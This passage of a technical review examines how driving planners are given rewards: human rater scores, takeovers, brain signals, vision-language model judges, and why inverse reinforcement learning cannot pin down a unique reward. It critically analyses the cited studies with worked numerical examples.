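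Papers also describe the formula differently. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) and *NTR* (2026), which both use it to test planners, describe a version that uses the nearest rated trajectory instead of the highest value. If raters had also given a low score to a trajectory that brakes late, this version would apply that low score to the planner in the example, while the version in Waymo's paper would still give it 10.

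A planner that crashes far from any rated trajectory gets the same minimum score of 4 as one that finds a sensible solution the raters never saw.

### What the rater feedback score agrees with

Xu and colleagues compared 19 planners submitted to Waymo's public ranking. They report only a mild correlation between the rater feedback score and average distance to the recorded drive, and give no coefficient. WayNet had one of the smallest distances but a much lower rater feedback score than most. HMVLM was further from the recorded drive than many but ranked near the top.

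This divergence shows that the two numbers measure different things, but not which is closer to people's judgment. A direct test would compare the formula's scores with raters' scores for the planners' own trajectories. Xu and colleagues instead checked that the formula's score rose as they improved a model in ways that should help in rare scenes. It rose from 7.14 to 7.39 with training on such scenes, more cameras and several attempts per scene.

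Poutine, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that outputs a trajectory as text, shows what training on the scores can add. Rowe and colleagues first trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes, without using any rater's judgment. It then scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, compared with 8.13 for the recorded drives, some by people and some by automated cars.

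The team then fine-tuned Poutine on fewer than 500 rated scenes, with the rater feedback score as the reward. Like AlphaDrive, Poutine learned by comparing trajectories in groups, with eight per scene. Fine-tuning raised the score on the hidden test scenes from 7.91 to 7.99, and Poutine came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge.

Poutine scored 7.91 before it used any ratings, and fine-tuning on rater scores added 0.08, a small gain on a scale from 4 to 10. Xu and colleagues see its success as evidence for using rater scores as the reward, and compare it with AutoVLA, which used distance to the recorded drive as its reward and scored 7.56. But most of Poutine's lead over AutoVLA came before the fine-tuning, so it has other causes, such as different training data. Because the reward and the test use the same formula, the gain also doesn't show that raters would prefer the fine-tuned planner's driving.

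### Raters who judge style or realism

Other projects have asked people simpler questions. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Li, Ren and colleagues wanted a planner to drive more aggressively. They first tried to have people label driving styles by hand but found this inefficient. They then identified the kinds of scene in which style matters from records of drivers taking over from the automated system. These records were sorted into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

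The reward for fine-tuning is the negative distance between the planner's trajectory and the aggressive driver's, so the planner learns to imitate the recorded driving. People's judgments help select the recordings, but the reward does not include human comparisons of pairs of trajectories.

Li and colleagues used comparisons only for the evaluation. Five professional annotators viewed 199 clips and chose the trajectory that better fitted the aggressive style, without knowing which planner had produced which trajectory. The fine-tuned planner did at least as well as the original in 75% of the comparisons, while ordinary supervised training on the same clips achieved 65%. Both figures include ties, but Li and colleagues don't report how many there were.

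The annotators judged whether the driving was aggressive, not whether it was safe. The paper cites a NAVSIM score of 94.0 as evidence that the planner still stays within safety limits, but that score appears to come from the model before it was fine-tuned for aggressive driving.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) asked labelers to judge realism. They used a traffic model to simulate five continuations of each of 500 recorded street scenes. Labelers picked the most realistic continuation or said that none was realistic, in which case the original recording counted as the preferred version. Picking one of the five gives four pairwise preferences. The team trained a reward model on the preferences, then used it to fine-tune the traffic model.

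In one test, a reward model reduced the share of simulated vehicles that collided or left the road from 27.1% to 5.4%. It also reduced that share for two traffic models that had not produced any of the labeled scenes, though by less, from 31.4% to 23% for one and from 39% to 22% for the other.

| Study | What people judged | Number of people | Number of judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
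| Xu and colleagues | Quality of three trajectories in a rare scene | Not reported | 5,952 scores | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Which of two trajectories is more aggressive | 5 | Up to 995 per pair of planners | Not reported |
| Cao and colleagues | Most realistic of five simulated scenes | Not reported | 500 choices | Not reported |

Without agreement figures, it is hard to know how much of such data is noise. If two raters make independent errors and each picks the better trajectory 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs. At 60% accuracy, they agree on 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues averaged the five annotators' answers to reduce individual bias and acknowledged that annotations can be subjective and inconsistent.

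*TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver monitoring, originally planned to use two independent raters but replaced them with a discussion committee of five, so nobody can estimate how closely independent raters would have agreed. Even high agreement would not show that the raters were right, because they could all make the same mistake.

### One crash in six million clips

Human drivers in the US have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A car at 30 mph covers a twelfth of a mile in 10 seconds, so about one 10-second clip in 6 million would contain a crash. Someone who watched such clips for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would see about one crash every eight years.

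If one planner crashes twice as often as another and a rater compares one random clip from each, the chance that either clip contains a crash is about one in 2 million. In all other comparisons, the rater must judge by something else, such as how close the car came to others or how smoothly it braked. These cues can be signs of danger, but a person can't learn from the clips how strongly the cues are linked to crashes.

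Choosing rare scenes helps a great deal, but it still leaves too few crashes to measure their rate reliably. If every crash happened within the 0.03% of miles that Waymo's search selects, there would be one crash per 150 miles of such driving, or one per 900 recordings of 20 seconds at 30 mph. The dataset's 4,021 recordings would then contain four or five crashes, few enough that chance could hide a doubling of the crash rate.

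Raters can also judge hypothetical trajectories, many of which do end in a collision. They consider what would happen if the car followed the trajectory and everyone else moved as recorded. Their judgments identify trajectories that would certainly have led to a crash in that scene. They don't show how often a trajectory that just misses a cyclist would hit one, because that depends on how often cyclists swerve.

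To weigh risk against delay, a planner requires the probability of a crash. Suppose a crash is as bad as a million seconds of delay, and passing a slow vehicle saves 10 seconds. If passing leads to a crash once in 10,000 times, the expected harm equals 100 seconds of delay, and the car should wait. If it leads to a crash once in a million times, the expected harm equals 1 second, and the car should pass. The clip may look the same in both cases, so a rater who correctly says that waiting is safer may still not know which probability applies.

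Cao and colleagues' results show that driving can look realistic while its crash rate is far from realistic. After fine-tuning, 5.4% of vehicles still collided or left the road in a ten-second scene. That is more than 300,000 times the rate of one in 6 million, although many of these failures would be too minor for a police report.

A participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's study underestimated risk by mistaking collisions for near misses, while Motional's safety drivers erred toward needless caution. Neither study measured how large such errors typically are.

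### What raters see, and when the clip ends

Waymo's raters can move forward in the recording and see what the other road users did next, so their scores may show outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose a ball rolls out between two parked cars and no child follows it. A trajectory that slows down may lose a point for overly conservative braking, while one that holds its speed keeps all 10. If a child follows one ball in a hundred, slowing down was still the right decision. A reward trained on many such scores would teach the planner to hold its speed.

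Raters who see only the moments before the decision would avoid this bias, but they would have to imagine what might happen. To measure the bias, Waymo could show the same scenes to two groups of raters and hide the seconds after the decision from one group. An earlier judgment can also influence a later one. In *TriDrive*, raters knew their earlier judgments when they judged the timing of an outcome, and the paper warns that this may have anchored their answers.

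The choice of the critical moment causes a related problem. Xu and colleagues tell raters to pick a frame in which the car has already started to react, so that its earlier motion doesn't bias the result. But planners in Waymo's test also receive the car's motion over the past four seconds. If the car has begun to brake, a planner can get a good score by continuing to brake, even if it has not detected the hazard.

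Viewpoint also matters. Waymo's tool displays maps, camera images and the labeled positions of other road users, and Cao and colleagues' labelers watched videos with the map and vehicles marked. A map makes gaps easy to compare but probably conveys speed and harsh braking less well than riding in the car. Neither team tested whether a different view would change people's answers. Cao and colleagues say anyone with driving experience can do the labeling after a short introduction. This is plausible for spotting a car that drives through another, but estimating risk is a different skill.

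A short clip can also end before the danger becomes visible. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, it will hit that car after 8 seconds. A five-second trajectory ends with a gap of 15 metres, so the rater has to judge whether a collision would follow. Longer clips would show more of the consequences, but raters would have to condense more events into a single score.

### Adding reasons to choices

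One proposed improvement is to ask people why they prefer a trajectory, as Basu and colleagues did with their feature questions. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), the reason determines how strongly a preference counts. A person compares two clips from a car-racing game and says whether safety was the reason for their choice. In one example from the paper, the target probability is 1 for a preference based on safety and 0.75 for any other preference.

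Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. With a target of 1, training keeps widening the gap, so the reward model learns a larger penalty for unsafe driving than for slow driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that such reasons can make the car drive more safely, though performance sometimes drops. But the researchers chose the targets of 1 and 0.75, and the unsafe events were visible, such as driving onto the grass or hitting another car.

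Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, with reasons such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". Their reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reason. Adding the learned reward to a hand-written one increased the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%. This increase measures the combined benefit of the choices and the reasons.

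The reason a rater gives for a preference can show that they cared about clearance and not speed, but it can't correct their estimate of how much clearance is enough.

### Takeovers and brain signals

A driver who takes over responds to a real or simulated situation as it happens, without knowing the outcome. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the supervisor where the car is about to go, so that they can intervene early. When the supervisor intervenes, the algorithm records their action as better than the car's. It applies the same preference to the next few situations the car was about to enter, on the assumption that it still holds there, so one takeover yields several preferences.

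Copying a correction to too many future steps can make it wrong. If the supervisor steers left around an obstacle, steering left is probably still right a moment later, but after a few seconds it could take the car off the road. Cai and colleagues prove that the learned policy's error depends on how well the added situations match those the car will meet and how often the copied corrections are wrong. They report that their method needs fewer interventions and demonstrations than earlier methods.

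Counting takeovers doesn't give a crash rate either. TreeIRL had about 6 safety takeovers per 100 miles. If each had prevented a crash, the planner alone would have crashed about 30,000 times as often as the human drivers in the calculation above, so most takeovers were probably precautions. Simulations can estimate which were necessary, but the answer depends on how they model other road users.

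Some researchers want to avoid asking people for judgments. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured brain activity with scalp electrodes while people drove in a virtual-reality simulator. They recruited 32 people and analyzed data from 20, excluding those who felt motion sick or were not engaged enough in the task. In one scenario, a car ahead braked unexpectedly every 4 to 7 seconds. Surprising events typically produce a peak in the brain signal 300 to 500 milliseconds later.

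A neural network learned to predict from images of the scene whether the peak would exceed 1.7 microvolts. The predicted probability became a penalty in a reward function that also had hand-written terms for collisions, standing still and the gap ahead. Zhuang and colleagues report that adding this penalty improved collision avoidance.

The signal is fast, and no one has to wear electrodes once the policy is trained. But the researchers chose the threshold partly because it split the training data in half, so a "strong" response is strong only relative to the other trials and doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. Surprises unrelated to the task also trigger the response. And a driver who has followed too closely for an hour may feel no surprise until the car ahead brakes.

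### Which judgments to leave to raters

Raters are most reliable when the evidence is in the clip. They can see whether a car hit something, left the road or stopped for no visible reason. The sharp drop in failures in Cao and colleagues' simulation suggests that a reward model can learn such things from a few hundred choices. Raters are also well suited to judging whether a maneuver looks aggressive or natural, which is a matter of human impression. They can often tell which of two clearly different trajectories leaves more room.

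Human raters should not set the collision penalty or the smallest acceptable gap, because both depend on how often close passes end in crashes. Crash records can supply some of that information. Engineers can also simulate the same pass of a cyclist many times, with the cyclist occasionally swerving, but the result depends on how often the simulated cyclist swerves, and short recordings contain few swerves.

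Under Waymo's scoring rules, raters consider safety, legality, reaction time, braking and efficiency separately before they arrive at a total. A team with access to the separate deductions could train a reward on those for braking and efficiency. It could then set the collision penalty from crash data or use a safety filter to handle dangerous trajectories.

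## Vision-language models as judges of driving

Waymo's raters scored fewer than 6,000 trajectories. A policy that learns by trial and error needs a reward at every step, and one of the driving experiments below ran for a million steps. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the rater with a vision-language model (VLM). They turn its output into a reward in three ways:

- Similarity: measure how well a camera image matches a sentence such as "the road is clear".
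- Comparison: ask which of two images or clips is better, then fit a reward model to the answers.
- Direct score: ask for a number for each image.

The best-known driving systems of 2024 used similarity. Later work on driving has added comparisons, and the general method for those comes from robotics.

### Rewarding a car for not looking like a crash

Most similarity rewards use CLIP, a 2021 model that turns an image or a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training moved the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the sentence's vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

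The obvious sentence for a driving reward is "the car drives safely". Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, argue that it doesn't work well because safe driving can look like almost anything, whereas a collision has a recognizable appearance. Their reward therefore describes only what to avoid:

reward = 1 − similarity between the scene and "a collision is happening"

The Bosch team tested this in Highway-env, a simple simulator in which the policy chooses only lane and speed changes. The simulator draws cars from above as rectangles, which were probably rare in CLIP's training data, so the team replaced them with pictures of cars. They also tried a video model, which received the last 30 frames, and a text version. They trained each policy in four-lane traffic and tested it 17 times in each setting. A run succeeded if the car drove for 30 time steps without a collision.

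| Reward | Successes in training traffic | Successes in densest traffic | Distance in densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward for surviving | 17 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 424 |
| Survival plus speed (GRAD) | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 665 |
| LORD with images | 17 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 578 |
| LORD with video | 17 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 600 |
| LORD with text | 17 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 493 |

The constant reward contains no information about driving, yet it did almost as well as LORD with images. The video version did better, but a lead of five runs in 17 could be chance. In the text version, a hand-written formula calculates the time to collision and puts it in a sentence, for example that a collision will happen in two seconds. The language model then compares that sentence with the undesired one, so most of the judging happens in the formula.

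The choice of sentence made a larger difference. In the densest traffic, the image version succeeded in only 5 of the 17 runs with "White car drives safely" as the goal, and the text version succeeded in 4 with a similar sentence.

### How VLM-RL turns similarity into a target speed

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, contrast a desired description with an undesired one. They worked in the CARLA simulator, where the policy controls steering, throttle and brake directly. Their reward takes five steps:

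1. CLIP measures the similarity of the camera image to "the road is clear with no car accidents" and to "two cars have collided with each other on the road".
2. The program subtracts the second similarity from the first and halves the result.
3. It rescales this score so that −0.03 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1, and cuts off anything outside that range.
4. It multiplies the rescaled score by the maximum speed to get a target speed.
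5. It calculates how close the car's speed is to the target, then multiplies the result by three factors for lane position, heading and steadiness.

If an image has a similarity of 0.20 to the desired description and 0.23 to the undesired one, its score is −0.015, which rescales to 0.5. With a maximum speed of 30 km/h, the target speed is then 15 km/h. A car travelling at 15 km/h gets a speed factor of 1, and one at 30 km/h gets 0.5.

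CLIP therefore affects only the car's target speed, and a change of 0.06 in the difference between the two similarities is enough to move that target from zero to full speed. Engineers wrote everything else, including a bonus for completing the task and rules that end an episode if the car hits something, strays more than three metres from the centre line or hardly moves for 90 seconds. Because the reward is never negative, the car loses all the reward it could still have collected when an episode ends early. Ending the episode after a collision therefore works as a penalty, although the reward formula doesn't contain one for collisions.

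The researchers trained every method in the same small town with 20 other vehicles. The comparison methods include ChatScene's reward, which is a hand-written weighted sum, and Revolve's reward, which a language model wrote as code using human feedback. The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Routes completed per episode | Episodes with a collision | Speed at collision (km/h) |
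|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.3% | 3.0 |
| ChatScene | 17.4 | 2.0 | 88% | 10.1 |
| Revolve | 17.6 | 1.9 | 76% | 9.5 |
| LORD | 0.08 | 0.04 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| LORD plus a speed reward | 18.1 | 2.15 | 92% | 8.3 |
| VLM-RL | 17.4 | 4.4 | 68% | 2.6 |

The paper's two headline figures use different baselines from this table. The 10.5% lower collision rate is relative to Revolve, and the 104.6% higher route completion rate is relative to LORD with a speed reward.

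A collision rate of 68% is still very high, but VLM-RL also drove further in each episode. Since a collision ends the episode, its average distance of 1,780 metres implies about 2.6 km of driving per collision, compared with less than 0.9 km for ChatScene, Revolve and LORD with a speed reward. (The paper's own figures for collisions per kilometre are higher than this implies, but they also favor VLM-RL over these three.)

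The final test used the best version from each training run on ten fixed routes. VLM-RL completed 93% of its attempts and Revolve 83%, or about 28 and 25 out of 30. In the hardest of four unfamiliar towns, VLM-RL and ChatScene both completed 70%.

### How much of the result comes from CLIP?

VLM-RL doesn't test the same coded terms with a constant target speed, which would show what CLIP adds. Its closest experiment compares four sizes of CLIP. During a side collision, the largest model's score dropped sharply to −0.14, while the smallest model's stayed around −0.02. With the thresholds above, a score of −0.02 sets the target speed to about a third of the maximum, whether or not the car is hitting something. The policy trained with the smallest model drove more slowly but completed about as many routes as the one trained with the largest, so much of the route completion probably comes from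 the coded terms.

Larger models weren't consistently better. The policy trained with the second-largest model drove at only about 2 km/h, and the one trained with the second-smallest drove fastest and collided most. The team set the rescaling thresholds by trial and error, and these may happen to suit the largest model.

In a plot of one drive, the similarity to the clear road fell and the similarity to a collision rose as the car approached a stationary vehicle and hit it. The same happened in another drive, where the car slowed down and stopped properly behind a stationary vehicle. In these examples, CLIP seems to respond to how close the other vehicle is rather than whether the car will stop in time, so the score is not an estimate of collision risk. It can still be useful, because the coded speed term turns closeness into a reason to slow down.

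### Learning from comparisons instead

Researchers can fit a reward model to a VLM's comparisons using the same procedure as for human preferences. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *RL-VLM-F* on seven simulated tasks, none of which involved driving: balancing a pole on a cart and six robot manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or folding a cloth.

The policy acts and stores images of the results. The program then draws random pairs of images and asks the VLM how well each one meets a goal stated in text. A second query turns this analysis into a label: the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no clear difference. The program drops the undecided pairs and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then trains the policy on the new reward and repeats the cycle.

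Comparisons led to better policies than direct scores from the same VLM on every task. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on direct scores always output zero, probably because most of the VLM's scores were zero.

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), however, reports that absolute ratings use a VLM's feedback more efficiently than comparisons do. It introduces ERL-VLM, a method that asks the VLM for such ratings.

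In *CoRe* (2026), Ni, Lu and Cai tested both approaches on seven robot tasks, three of which Wang and colleagues had also used. On average, ERL-VLM succeeded in 37.0% of attempts and RL-VLM-F in 56.8%.

CoRe, which does not involve driving, combines a VLM's comparisons with rewards written as code. A language model writes several candidate reward functions, and CoRe keeps the one that agrees most often with the VLM's comparisons of short videos. A neural network then learns a second reward from the same comparisons to capture what the code misses. CoRe adds the two rewards after limiting each to the range from −0.5 to 0.5.

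This combination succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on the seven tasks. Averaging the paper's per-task figures gives about 83% for the coded part alone and about 59% for the learned part alone. The full method needed 150 to 500 comparisons per task, and an average training run cost $0.37 in model fees and took just over two hours.

A planner team could use the same division, with code scoring collisions and progress and a learned part judging whether a yield looks natural. But the team would have to change the limits, because if both parts had equal ranges, a strong preference from the VLM could cancel the largest coded penalty. A smooth collision might then score as well as a rough but safe stop.

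### Driving judges since 2025

*DriveMind* (2025), which introduces a driving system with two VLMs, criticizes earlier rewards based on the similarity between an image and a sentence because they do not show whether the car can physically follow the motion. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) still describes similarity as the technical foundation for using VLMs as rewards.

*VL-DPO* (2026) instead uses a VLM's comparisons of trajectories to fine-tune a model that predicts the car's motion, without first training the VLM on driving. Imitating a trajectory that people preferred was a strong baseline. Adding the VLM's choice of maneuver improved results, and its comparisons brought the largest gains. The method still includes imitation, so the VLM refines what the model learned from people.

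Other teams use VLMs to evaluate planners. *DriveCritic* (2025) uses one to choose the more reasonable of two trajectories. The model receives three camera views, a map with the trajectories drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and rule-based scores for progress and lane keeping. *DriveJudge* (2026) lets a VLM decide which rule-based checks suit the scene. In both systems, hand-written rules supply part of the evidence, and the VLM judges how much they matter in context. That could help where a fixed formula such as NAVSIM's is too rigid, for instance when a car has to leave its lane to pass an obstacle.

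### Do the verdicts match people's?

DriveJudge tests how often an evaluator gives the higher score to the trajectory that people prefer, using 862 pairs from DriveCritic's validation data. GPT-4 labeled the pairs and people then verified the labels, so they may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves. The researchers also removed ambiguous pairs. A high score would therefore show that an evaluator handles clear cases, but a planner often has to choose between trajectories that are nearly equally good.

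The most encouraging comparison between VLM and human judgments comes from a racing game. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that a VLM agreed with human experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. At least two people labeled each pair, so agreement between people provides a proper baseline. But the set of pairs was small, and the VLM received trajectory data as well as video. Racing experts also judge driving by different criteria than passengers do.

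Results are less favorable on questions about ordinary driving scenes. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best model answered 57% of the questions correctly, slightly below the 62.5% for people. Matching people would not make a model a reliable judge, because they missed more than a third of the questions.

None of these tests measures whether a VLM's judgments predict collisions. LORD and VLM-RL both plot the reward during simulated collisions, and it often drops. To be useful as a risk estimate, the reward would also have to stay high when a similar-looking situation ends safely. A better test would show the VLM many clips that stop a few seconds before the outcome, then compare its scores with how often the simulated cars crashed.

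### Where the errors come from

Vision-language models are particularly weak at judging speed. In the study of driving scenes, models scored between 0.07 and 0.25 at detecting acceleration and between 0.08 and 0.33 at estimating direction, where 1 is perfect. A single image cannot show speed. If a car is 20 metres behind another, the image looks the same whether the gap is steady or closing at 10 m/s, which would leave two seconds before a collision.

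In CoRe's tests, the VLM judged more accurately from videos than from single images. It picked the better of two videos in 51.5% of cases, picked the worse one in 15.0% and gave no preference in the rest. With single images, it was right in 41.6% of cases and wrong in 15.6%. But *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses single images, on the grounds that judgments of videos and multiple images are less reliable in complex scenes. CoRe's videos showed a few objects on a table, with the robot arm made invisible, so its results don't show whether video would also help on a busy street.

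VLMs also struggle to judge small differences. Wang and colleagues found that the VLM's labels became less accurate and more often undecided as the two images became more alike. This is a problem for planners because their candidates are often similar. DriveIRL's differ mainly in speed, so a VLM comparing them would have to judge small differences in the quantity it reads worst. Giving the VLM speeds and distances as numbers would spare it from reading them from images, but a planner already has those numbers and can use them in a coded feature.

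Distance and orientation cause further errors, at least in models small enough that they might run on a car's computer. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) tests such models on objects up to 20 metres away and beyond 30 metres, and finds that telling left from right is particularly difficult for them. A judge that confuses the two could approve a lane change towards a car that it wrongly places on the other side.

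Wording matters less when coded terms make up more of the reward. LORD's results depended heavily on whether the sentence described safety or a collision, but VLM-RL had a success rate of 75% with only a description of the desired situation and 77% with only a description of the undesired one. Using both raised it to 93%.

LORD and VLM-RL use their large models only in training, so the models' inference time doesn't delay the finished policy. Delay matters more if the VLM has to rank candidates while the car is driving. VLMs can also refuse to answer. The study of driving scenes excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro because it refused more than 90% of the questions, which the researchers attribute to its safety filters.

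### Policies that satisfy the judge

In CARLA, LORD's policy earned its reward without doing the task. The car barely moved, so it seldom looked like it was in a collision and collected a high reward, but it completed almost no routes. Adding a speed reward got the car moving, but then 92% of episodes ended in a collision.

VLM-RL's plots show that when the car left the road, the image became less similar to both descriptions, and the contrast between them hardly changed. The similarity score therefore barely penalized the departure, and only the coded terms discouraged it. Adding a sentence about leaving the road might fix this case, but engineers would need a sentence for every fault they can think of, including running red lights, which VLM-RL doesn't cover.

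Coded rewards also have loopholes, and a VLM can help to find them. In one of CoRe's tasks, a robot rewarded only for driving in a nail learned to strike it with the hammer's handle. Ni and colleagues use the VLM's comparisons to reject reward functions that encourage such behavior. Similarly, a car might make good progress by cutting across a petrol station forecourt, which a person or a VLM could notice even if no rule mentions it.

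### Preferences of unknown origin

One reason to use VLMs as judges is scale. CoRe's few hundred comparisons cost less than a dollar, while Bıyık and Sadigh needed ten people to collect 1,500 answers. A VLM may also recognize objects and situations that nobody has written a feature for, such as a flock of birds on the road, and it can give reasons for its judgments that engineers can check.

DriveCritic gave GPT-5 the answer that people had chosen and asked it to write reasoning that leads to that answer. The reasoning may be sensible but differ from people's own reasons for choosing it. A model trained on such examples can give a convincing explanation that reveals little about how it reached its verdict.

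The main objection is that nobody chose the people whose judgments a VLM reflects. VLM-RL's version of CLIP learned from 2.32 billion captioned images, and LORD's video model learned from clips of people demonstrating everyday tasks. Neither collection records how passengers want to travel or how much room a cyclist needs. Many pictures with "collision" in the caption probably show the aftermath, so a model would learn from them what a crash looks like but not what leads up to one. Driving customs also differ between countries, and it isn't clear which country's customs a general model's judgments reflect. Wang and colleagues warn that biases in the VLM may carry over to the reward and the policy, and advise examining how the policy behaves before using it where safety matters.

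This objection is stronger for questions of style and fairness, such as how long a car should wait behind a bicycle before passing, than for questions that most people answer the same way. For example, a model's judgment of whether a car has hit something does not depend much on whose captions it learned from.

Training the VLM on judgments from a known group of people, as DriveCritic does with human preferences, partly answers the objection. Those people then set the standard, and the VLM applies it to more scenes than they could view. But the VLM also learns their mistakes about collision risk, and on scenes unlike those they judged, its answers again depend on its earlier training.

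## Why many rewards fit the same driving

Even perfect recordings of a flawless driver would not reveal that driver's reward function, because many functions explain the same driving. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything. Trajectories A, B and C behind the slow vehicle then all score zero, so all three are optimal and any choice the driver makes fits the reward.

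*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) suggests choosing the reward that separates the observed behavior most clearly from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward but can select a more extreme reward than the behavior supports. Suppose the driver always chooses A, and both weights must lie between 0 and 1. A then wins by the widest margin with a closeness weight of 1 and a delay weight of 0. This choice implies that the driver doesn't mind delay at all, although any closeness weight above the delay weight would explain the driving.

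Two rewards that fit the same recordings can lead to different driving once the surroundings change. This ambiguity undermines one of the main reasons for learning a reward, Arora and Doshi's argument that a reward carries over to changed surroundings better than a policy does.

### What maximum entropy settles

Maximum-entropy IRL also excludes the zero reward, unless the driver chooses A, B and C equally often. The method gives each trajectory a single probability, but several sets of weights can produce the same probabilities. The reward therefore may not be unique, although *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that researchers often use maximum entropy to obtain the unique reward function.

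In the running example, closeness and delay always add up to 1, so the recordings determine only the difference between the weights, not their sum. Adding 5 to both weights adds 5 to every cost and doesn't change any probability.

The training procedure determines the sum instead. Each learning step raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, so the sum stays at its starting value. Earlier, both weights started at 1, and one choice of A moved them to 1.367 and 0.633. If they had started at 6, the same choice would have moved them to 6.367 and 5.633. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, can also determine the sum. A penalty that grows with the squares of the weights favors 0.367 and −0.367, the smallest pair with the same gap.

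In a new scene, the car has two options. E has a closeness of 0.1 and a delay of 0.5, while F has a closeness of 0.4 and no delay.

| What settled the sum | Closeness weight | Delay weight | Cost of E | Cost of F | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights started at 1 | 1.367 | 0.633 | 0.45 | 0.55 | E |
| Both weights started at 6 | 6.367 | 5.633 | 3.45 | 2.55 | F |
| Penalty on squared weights | 0.367 | −0.367 | −0.15 | 0.15 | E |

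All three pairs of weights explain the driver's behavior behind the slow vehicle equally well, so the choice between E and F depends on the engineer's starting point or penalty. The third pair even rewards delay, so a planner using it picks the slower of two trajectories with the same closeness.

An engineer can check for this problem before training by looking for a weighted combination of features that has the same value for all the candidates within each scene. The recordings cannot determine how much such a combination should count.

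### What sets the size of a collision weight

Suppose the candidates also include X, which hits the slow vehicle. X has a closeness of 1, a delay of 0 and a collision feature of 1. If the closeness and delay weights stay at 1, A, B and C each have a cost of 1, and X has a cost of 1 plus the collision weight.

No driver in the recordings chooses X, so the gradient for the collision weight equals the probability the model assigns X. This probability never reaches zero, so the weight keeps growing, just as the gap between the weights does when a driver always chooses A.

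With regularization, the strength of the penalty determines where the weight stops. Suppose the engineer maximizes

average log-probability of the recordings − ½ × penalty strength × (collision weight)²

The last column of the table shows how much collision risk a planner that minimizes expected cost would accept to reduce delay by 0.1.

| Penalty strength | Learned collision weight | Probability of X | Accepted collision risk |
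|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.0001 | 6.3 | 0.06% | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | 10.4 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Every row uses the same recordings. If the engineer uses the total log-probability instead of the average, having 100 times as many crash-free recordings has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times weaker. Without a penalty, the weight depends on when training stops.

If the recordings included crashes, the best weight would be finite, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose each clip offers the choice between A, B, C and X, and one clip in 6 million contains a crash, as in the earlier estimate for ten-second clips. The best weight is then about 14.5, and the planner would still accept a collision risk of 0.7% to reduce delay by 0.1. Most crashes are accidents, but the formula treats a crash as an option that drivers occasionally choose, so the weight reflects how rarely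 drivers crash more than how much they want to avoid crashing.

If no candidate contains a collision, the model's expected number of collisions is zero. The recordings contain no collisions either, so the gradient for the collision weight is zero. The weight then keeps its starting value, or shrinks to zero if training includes a regularization penalty. This applies to any collision weight trained with a collision-free sampler like Wu and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the weight by hand.

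### What unlimited data would leave open

More recordings would not remove all of this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, even if the data were unlimited and came from people who behave exactly as the algorithm expects.

One such change is potential shaping, which gives points for entering a situation and takes them back later:

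new reward = old reward + γ × potential of the next situation − potential of the current one

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Over an endless drive, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting situation, which is the same for every trajectory from that start. Suppose being in the left lane has a potential of 5, and γ is close to 1. The car gains about 5 points by moving left and loses them over time. A driver who plans far ahead behaves the same with or without this bonus. But a planner that scores only the next four seconds might move left because it counts the gain and misses most of the later loss.

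Another change redistributes reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a cyclist swerves in 1% of close passes. One reward function gives +1 for a pass without a swerve and −99 for a pass with one, which averages 0. Another gives 0 in both cases, so both functions explain the same driving on this road. On a road where cyclists swerve in 5% of close passes, the averages are −4 and 0, so the two functions no longer value close passes equally.

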